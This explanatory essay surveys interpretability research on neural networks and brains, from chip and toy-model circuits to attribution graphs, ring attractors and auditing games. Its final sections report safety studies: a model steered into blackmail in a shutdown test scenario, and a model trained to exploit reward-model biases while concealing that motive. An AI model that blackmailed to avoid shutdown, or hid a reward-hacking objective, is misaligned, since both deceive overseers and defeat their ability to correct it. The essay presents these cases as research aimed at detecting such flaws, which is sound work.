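In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor without noise and remove any of them, and they found some that were needed for only one of the games.

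| Analysis | Result | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | A few types, some of which matched basic logic elements | The types didn't show what the chip computes |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some were needed for only one game | The games differ only in their software |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The relation was indirect, and the transistors don't represent brightness |
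| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms have no separate function |
| Influence of one region's activity on another's | Some real links between parts of the chip | It didn't show what information passed along them |
| Dimension reduction | Components that followed the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | These signals coordinate the computation without showing what it is |

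The single-unit methods, tuning curves and removals, produced plausible labels that were wrong. Dimension reduction, a population method, found real signals that matter to the chip, but someone who didn't already know about clocks would have had trouble interpreting them. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy an engineer would describe, from transistors to logic gates to registers and instructions.

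Critics replied that a processor is a poor model of a brain. One missing transistor can stop a chip, whereas brains usually survive the loss of a neuron, and evolution doesn't arrange functions the way engineers do. Jonas and Kording acknowledged such differences. The critics' stronger objection was that the study left out what good experimenters do, which is to vary the input, form a hypothesis and design the next experiment to test it. Start-up sequences with nobody playing give very little variation, and an experimenter who fed the chip pairs of numbers could probably have found the part that adds them.

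Even if the objection is right, more data of the same kind would not have helped, because the recordings were already perfect. The researchers lacked a hypothesis about what the chip computes. Interpretability researchers with full access to a model's activations often lack one about the model.

### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition means dividing a sum by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer does this with 113 in place of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those first, and only much later began to answer the remaining pairs correctly.

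They found that the network uses trigonometry. For numbers modulo p and a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The network then does the following:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa).
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

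On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5). For 9 + 5, the identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answers 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2, so a second circle with k = 5, on which each hour is 150°, helps separate them from 2.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Total with k = 1 and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
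| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the lead would be only 0.0015. Nanda's network used five frequencies. Removing any of the five made its answers worse, while removing other frequencies did not.

Unit, circuit and population accounts can all describe this network. In the unit account, the activations of most MLP units follow waves at one of the five frequencies. At frequency 14, a wave peaks at about every eighth number. A researcher who listed the inputs that activate such a unit most might see 3, 11, 19 and 27 and call the unit polysemantic, although it has a simple description in terms of waves. In the circuit account, the attention heads bring the two numbers together, the heads and the MLP multiply the waves, and the output weights score the answers.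 In the population account, the representations of the 113 numbers form a separate ring for each frequency, each in a suitable plane.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions this network as one whose strategy researchers understood only in retrospect, because people would add the numbers quite differently. Once the researchers had the idea, they could check it on every possible input. Others have since written mathematical proofs about small networks they had reverse-engineered.

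### Two algorithms with the same ring

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn another algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs.

On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 1 and 1 all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is in the direction of 210°, half a radius from the centre. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is in the same direction, 0.87 of a radius out. For 1 and 1, it is on the opposite side, on the circle at 30°. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding a slice of pizza. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every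 line. Using several frequencies, each with its own circle, helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues got mostly pizza networks when they fixed the attention to be uniform, and mostly clock networks when they left it free. Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran both in parallel. A plot of the numbers would show a ring in either case, so the researchers told the algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depended on the distance between the two numbers, as they should under the pizza algorithm.

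Here the population account was correct but incomplete. A circuit account of one network would have been wrong about the other, even though both learned the same task. A safety argument based on one model's circuit therefore needs rechecking after the developer retrains the model or changes its design.

### Attribution graphs

Nobody can work through a large language model by hand in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes a partly automatic method that draws a circuit for one prompt at a time. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

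The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to produce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here ŷₗ is the approximation of the MLP output at layer l, aₘ lists the activations of the features that read at layer m, and Dₘₗ contains the directions they write at layer l. Training penalises errors in ŷ and large numbers of active features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token, and its average reconstruction error is 21.7%.

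Errors build up when the replacement runs by itself. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text.

To study one prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an "error node" and fix the attention at the values it had in the original model. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output, but only because the researchers made it do so. The match is therefore no evidence that both compute the output in the same way. In the local model, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions:

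contribution = activation of the source feature × connection strength

Suppose "say Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from everything else. Its total input is then 4, and the graph shows where each part came from. Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then group similar features by hand.

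For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later found a comparable circuit in the ordinary MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the answer by steering small groups of those units. The intermediate step is therefore not just a product of the transcoder.

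The graph for 36 + 59 shows several parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while another uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to get the final digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. They also admit that they had mislabelled many features from example texts before they plotted them over every two-digit sum, a complete check that would be possible for few features related to refusal or deception.

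### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases show only a small part of the mechanism. The one-quarter figure is based on their own judgement, and they drew the published examples from the successes.

Some of the missing computation is in the attention heads. When Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the original graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not why it had attended to that option. In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, a method Goel and colleagues later used to study harm pressure. They found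 that the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and that moving this feature to another option could change the answer.

The researchers also explained how Haiku finishes a sentence about "Aunt" with "Sally" when that name has appeared before. Certain attention heads match a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers prevented 3 to 10% of the heads from matching that feature, the model gave other typical aunts' names. They could get this effect with fewer than half as many heads if they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests self-repair. Because the extension uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, the steps through the MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

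Error nodes are more worrying for safety. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with strange spelling and capitals. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text, so it may work worst on the unusual inputs that an auditor most wants to understand. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give a false answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

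Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by disturbing features in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph also had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a much better source of hypotheses than guesswork. The individual case studies are weaker tests than they look, because the researchers often changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

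### Replacement models that take shortcuts

A transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs without using the network's method. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, describes a network that computes the absolute value of x with two units, one for positive numbers and one for negative. If one input is very common in training, a transcoder can reduce its total activity by giving that input its own feature, even though the network treats it like any other number.

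*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, shows a more serious failure. In its two-layer test network, the first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but computed the final answer directly from the inputs, so the resulting circuit had no second step.

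The training penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features that each write to one layer would have a total of 2. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than adding a later one, even if the later one matches a real step in the model.

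Since this bias removes steps, it doesn't cast much doubt on the step through Texas. It matters more when a graph shows no intermediate step, because an auditor who finds a direct path from a question to an answer can't rule out that the model made a hidden plan.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ask whether transcoders are necessary. They examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that read and write almost the same directions as a single MLP unit. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" accounted for more than half of all feature activity. Neuron features also recurred much more often across training runs. In the smallest dictionary they tested, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with roughly 9% of other features. The contrast is less clear in their largest dictionary, where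 about half of the recurring features were not neuron features.

Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only a model's most active units worked worse than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result, then trained a simple linear correction to the units' combined output. The corrected units changed the model's predictions less than the transcoder did, although they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Transcoders are better at finding specific phrases, though. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to that phrase, but almost none of the individual units did.

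### Many explanations for one network

Reproducing a network's behaviour perfectly doesn't establish how the network produces it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability by listing every candidate explanation of very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or (either input, but not both).

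They first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own, and found 85 such circuits. They could interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They then started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways, even when the researchers tested them with activation patching.

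As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

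Two simple formulas show how this can matter. Write [z] for z when it is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(a, b) = [a + b] − 2[a + b − 1]

g(a, b) = [a − b] + [b − a]

Both formulas, f and g, give exclusive-or for every combination of 0 and 1, but for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, f gives 1 and g gives 0. An auditor who had tested the network only on 0s and 1s could defend either formula as an explanation of it, and the prediction for the new input would depend on which one the auditor chose.

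Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree on every input that matters. The researchers also consider choosing the simplest explanation, but doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a rival. Their networks are tiny. A language model uses each of its parts for far more, which may rule out some alternative explanations, but nobody has shown this. An auditor can still make progress by finding inputs on which the remaining explanations disagree and running the model on them.

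### Connections that look functional

An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt, but a safety guarantee has to cover many. The natural next step is to read the connections between features from the weights, which are the same for every input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that interference weights are a central obstacle to this, and that avoiding them was the main reason for studying single prompts.

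Turner and colleagues give an example from their one-layer transformer. The model should complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so the error rarely appears in the output.

Researchers measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it makes predictions better or worse. A connection's size was a poor guide to both. For example, the largest positive inputs to one feature that detects line breaks came from the token's position in the text, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancelled them. Most of the connections with the greatest effect on the output improved the model's predictions.

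The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, but about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions and features. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 but still left nearly 50 million connections to explain. Keeping only 1% damaged the model's predictions badly. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of ranking connections.

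All these measurements are averages over training text, but an attacker may find an input that activates both ends of a connection that ordinary text never uses. Leaving such connections out makes the explanation easier to read and barely changes its predictions for ordinary text, but the explanation may then omit the path an attack would use.

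## Models that derive population activity from wiring

Some models start from a pattern of connections between neurons and calculate how the population's activity should change, so experimenters can test them against either the wiring or the activity. The best-tested example is a theory of how animals keep track of which way they are facing.

### The ring attractor

Rats have cells that fire when the head points in a particular direction, even in the dark. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists proposed networks that could sustain such a signal. Imagine the cells arranged in a circle by preferred direction. In one version, the connection between cells that prefer θᵢ and θⱼ has the strength

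wᵢⱼ = −J₀ + J₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

If J₀ is 1 and J₁ is 2, cells whose directions differ by less than 60° excite each other, and cells further apart inhibit each other. A group of neighbouring active cells, called a bump, then sustains its own activity and silences the rest. Because the wiring is the same all the way round, the bump can rest at any angle. These resting states form a ring in state space, and activity pushed off the ring returns to it, so theorists call the network a ring attractor. To move the bump, theorists added two more groups of cells, one active in left turns and one in right turns. Each group passes activity to heading cells on one side.

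Two decades later, Seelig and Jayaraman imaged neurons in fruit flies walking on a ball in a virtual-reality arena (*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, 2015). In the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain, they found a bump of activity that followed the fly's heading. In darkness the bump moved as the fly turned, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

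A bump could also be a copy of a signal generated elsewhere. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create an artificial bump at another place on the ring. The original bump faded as the new one formed. After the light went off, the artificial bump settled at the height of a natural bump and stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to nearby positions. By contrast, in a network that picks one winner among separate groups of cells, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Changing the activity of the ring's cells changed the network's state, so these cells are part of the mechanism.

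Kim and colleagues also compared two forms of the theory. In the cosine version above, moving the bump further should take a stronger input. In a version with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition, the same strength should be enough for any distance. The laser power needed to make the bump jump 90° and 180° did not differ significantly, which favours narrow excitation. Results from tethered flight in the dark fitted the theory less well. The bump persisted but seldom followed the fly's turns, perhaps because tethering removes the normal sensation of rotating.

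Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found the turning cells, each of which responds to the fly's heading and to turns in one direction. Electron microscopy later confirmed that their connections to the heading cells are shifted to one side, as the theory requires.

The theorists had correctly predicted a single persistent bump, competition between bumps, and turning cells with lopsided connections. They had not predicted that the cells would lie in a physical ring, since the circle in the theory describes only which cells connect to which. They had also left open which of several wirings an animal would use. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2021) describes two extra cell types at the edges of the network, which may close a gap in the ring. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*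 suggests that heading cells may connect to turning cells through other neurons, rather than directly as expected.

The theory was also meant for mammals, where their wiring has not yet been shown to match it. The activity of heading cells in mice forms a ring in state space, but the cells aren't physically arranged in a circle, and nobody has measured the connections between them, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*.

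### Connections built from two vectors

Most neurons outside the fly's compass have no such tidy arrangement. The cosine formula suggests how the same approach could work for them, because

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

Each term on the right is a number for the receiving cell times a number for the sending cell. A table of connections built this way from two lists of numbers is called an outer product, or a rank-one matrix. The whole cosine wiring, including the constant −J₀, is a sum of three outer products, however many cells there are.

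Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of this kind in which the lists can contain any numbers. With one outer product and no outside input, the connection from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of units, and the total input xᵢ to each unit changes as

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ (mᵢnⱼ/N) tanh(xⱼ)

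The function tanh turns a unit's input into an output between −1 and 1. Since mᵢ is the same in every term of the sum, it can move outside:

dx/dt = −x + κm, where κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The network therefore projects its activity onto n to get a single number, κ, and feeds κ back along m. Any part of x perpendicular to m receives no input and decays. When the activity stops changing, x equals κm, a point on the line through m.

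Suppose a network has four units, with m = (1, 1, −1, −1) and n = (2, 2, −2, −2), and starts at x = (0.4, 0, 0, 0). This starting state is the sum of (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which lies along m, and (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is perpendicular to m. The perpendicular part shrinks to less than 1% of its original size within five units of time. The part along m grows until κ = 2 tanh κ, which gives κ ≈ 1.9 and x ≈ (1.9, 1.9, −1.9, −1.9). Starting from (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) leads to the opposite state, so the network can store which of two events happened.

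The network can hold a memory only if the overlap, m · n/N, is greater than 1. Here it is 2. If n were (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the overlap would be 0.5 and the equation would become κ = 0.5 tanh κ. Its only solution is zero, so the activity would die out.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic added random connections to this structure, since real cortex is neither fully ordered nor fully random. The random part scatters activity in all the other directions and makes it chaotic when strong enough. Their theory still predicts the average behaviour if the network is large and the structured connections are individually weak. When the network receives an outside input I, its average activity should stay in the plane that contains m and I. They simulated 3,500 units and found this plane with PCA, even though the activity of individual units rose, fell or did both. Structured connections made of two outer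 products were enough for the network to perform a task in which the context determines which evidence counts, like the one Valerio Mante's team gave to monkeys.

This explains why single neurons can look so varied while the population traces a simple path. Each unit's average input is κmᵢ + Iᵢ, a mixture of the same two components in different proportions. A plot of the recorded activity shows the line along m but doesn't show n, and n determines which inputs will move the activity along that line. Two networks could therefore have identical plots at rest but respond to different inputs.

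### Fitting a small circuit to many neurons

Those networks had their structure designed in. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) look for hidden structure in a network that has learned a task by itself. Their method describes the activity y of many units as a mixture of a few nodes x that form a small circuit:

y = Qx

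dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here u is the task input, z is the response, and f sets negative values to zero. Each column of Q shows how one node's activity is spread over the units. Fitting the model adjusts Q and the connections w together until the circuit reproduces the recorded activity and gives the right responses.

Langdon and Engel applied this to simulated networks of 50 units trained on the colour-or-motion task. They used eight nodes: two for context, two for colour, two for direction of motion and two for choice. The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in one network's activity on new trials. In this circuit, the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes.

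A good fit alone would be weak evidence for this mechanism, so they checked it against the network's connections, which the fitting had not used. If the mechanism is right, QᵀWQ should approximately equal w_rec, where W is the full table of connections. The two correlated at 0.89.

Langdon and Engel then tested the small circuit by changing its connections in the full network. Suppose one node is spread over three units as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another as (0, 0, 1). Weakening the connection from the second node to the first by 1 means lowering the weights from unit 3 to units 1 and 2 by 0.6 and 0.8. They weakened two connections this way, neither of which corresponds to a single unit or connection in the full network. Weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes made colour influence the full network's judgements of motion, as the small circuit predicted. Weakening the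 connection from "red" to "right" made the network choose right less often when it had to judge colour.

The same networks clearly contained information that they did not use. A linear decoder could read the motion equally well whether the network was supposed to use it or ignore it. Pushing activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices, but a push of the same size along the circuit's motion direction did.

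The circuits in 200 networks trained from different random starts fell into three groups. All suppressed the irrelevant evidence, but two groups treated left and right, or red and green, unequally. Repeated fits to one network gave nearly the same connections (average correlation 0.98). This consistency is encouraging because Méloux and colleagues had found thousands of rival explanations for tiny networks, but it shows uniqueness only among eight-node circuits whose nodes have assigned roles.

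The evidence from the monkeys is less direct. Mante's team had concluded that irrelevant evidence reached the prefrontal cortex largely unsuppressed. Langdon and Engel fitted their circuit to the same recordings and found directions along which it was suppressed. Much of the suppression disappeared when they removed the connections between the model's nodes, so the two analyses probably disagree because they make different assumptions about interactions. The circuit's directions accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. The suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which supports the circuit, but nobody has tested it in monkeys by pushing activity along those directions.

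### When a manifold identifies its circuit

In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue that the manifold and the circuit are inseparable. Activity stays on a manifold because connections constrain it, and interactions between patterns on the manifold can form a circuit even when single neurons have mixed roles. Their main example is the fly's compass, where they call the match between wiring, activity and behaviour "perfect". That somewhat overstates the match, given the extra cell types, but the central prediction held.

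It is easier to infer the manifold from the wiring than the wiring from the manifold. Langdon and colleagues point out that a ring in state space can come from excitation between neighbouring heading cells, or from suitably arranged inhibition between heading cells and turning cells. The second would suit rodents, whose heading cells seem to lack strong connections with one another. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the wiring of the fly and the locust and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's circuit responds faster and the locust's tolerates more noise, differences that could not be predicted from the ring alone.

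Wiring alone doesn't determine activity either, so Langdon and colleagues want researchers to measure connections and activity in the same neurons, or to predict the effect of a disturbance and test the prediction. If the proposed circuit is a small one hidden in a large network, activity that starts in its subspace must also stay there. If activity leaves the subspace and returns through other units, the small circuit is missing part of the cause. Genkin and colleagues found that activity in the premotor cortex during choices was consistent with two competing pools of neurons, but by this standard the two-pool circuit is still a hypothesis.

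Even the description of the activity can change under closer study. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, re-examined a 100-unit network trained on Mante's task and reduced its behaviour in each condition to one variable:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + … + a₅η⁵

The equation predicted the full network's path closely. It also showed that, without sensory input, the apparent line attractor was a slow path towards a single stable point. With input, there were two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. To predict the effect of altering a connection, one would also need to know how the connections set the numbers a₁ to a₅.

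### How a language model counts characters

The most complete joint account of a behaviour in a large language model concerns line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. Its input tokens don't include character counts, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the maximum line length and the length of the next word. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually placed line breaks correctly by the third line.

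An attribution graph first led to ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. Averaging the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 produced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The ten features mark positions along this curve, so the feature account and the population account describe the same object. A linear probe could also read the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would have suggested a straight line.

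The curve matters because attention heads compare things by multiplying them. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would be 2,500 for a full 50-character line and 2,700 for a 60-character line with 45 characters used, so the line with more room would score higher.

Now suppose each number is a point on a circle, at 2° per character. A head can rotate the count forward by 10° before comparing, and the score becomes

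cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

This score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curve. The heads rotate the character count to line up with a slightly larger width, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. On a plain circle, the score is still 0.94 with 15 characters left. The real curve's extra twists in six dimensions make the peak sharper, much as extra frequencies did in modular addition.

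A single head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two. The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

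The count also comes from many heads. Each important head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. Roughly, the heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last break, multiply by the average token length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

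Interventions supported the account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace worsened the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing the activity in this subspace with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. After finding one head that detects the end of the line, the researchers also correctly predicted that others must exist.

Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols or delimiters. The idea of trying "@@" came from studying what particular heads in the circuit do on other text, and someone who had only the curve would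 have had no reason to try it.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* supports parts of this account. It finds features in open models with similar hill-shaped responses to position, and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it handles line breaks. It also reports that automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

### Predicting which features will steer a model

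Connections can also help when no one knows the shape of the manifold. In *Circuits Updates*, an Anthropic collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked at pairs of features that seem to mean the same thing. Two features in one model were both active on the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

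The effective feature connected to features later in the model for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. The researchers therefore tested the second feature by asking the model for the code for green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. The score is

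(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, 0.355 means the correct feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. That is only slightly better than guessing, and ten groups is a very small sample. The first row may be more important. It shows that example texts, the usual basis for labelling features, were barely better than guessing for predicting what a feature does.

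Goel and colleagues also tested a case more relevant to safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone in a test scenario where it is about to be shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Only strengthening that one made the model blackmail someone. This is one successful example and does not provide an error rate.

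The method ranks connections partly by how often the two features they connect are active together. This filters out many interference weights, but it also gives a low rank to connections that matter only on rare inputs.

### How far joint accounts have scaled

The fly's compass represents one angle. Langdon and Engel's simulated networks had 50 units in the main experiments and 150 in a further check, and performed a task with only a few variables. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) finds that the activity of networks trained on a common set of cognitive tasks has only two or three dimensions, and attributes this to the simplicity of the tasks. A small circuit may therefore fit such networks because their tasks are simple. If so, its fit gives no reason to expect that a small circuit would also fit a model that writes software.

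The line-break study shows that a joint account is possible in a commercial language model, and its predictions held on inputs that the researchers constructed to test it, but explaining this one narrow skill took a great deal of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without features and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for or where the model represented them. They say their geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that don't vary along a known scale. They also didn't work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. They had no geometric account of how the model chooses the next word, which is the part of the task that depends on meaning, and relied on features alone for it.

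## Trials on working models and on models trained to misbehave

A developer about to release a model has less time than the line-break study took, and usually doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for. Since 2025 researchers have tried interpretability tools on tasks closer to the developer's, such as finding a flaw that someone hid in a model, or explaining odd behaviour in a model close to release.

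### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count how often each tool leads investigators to it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model the motive of pleasing reward models, whatever the user wanted. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share. These included a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes and a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47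 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours.

Of the four teams that took part, three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found its objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and didn't find it. The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both. Anyone who found the Oxford documents in the training data would have had little left to work out.

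Later in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. It found the motive in 13% of runs, and in 42% when a supervising agent pooled the findings of many runs. Sparse autoencoders helped only if their training text included the invented documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an autoencoder may work mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating data. Such a search does not help if the flaw has no obvious source in the data.

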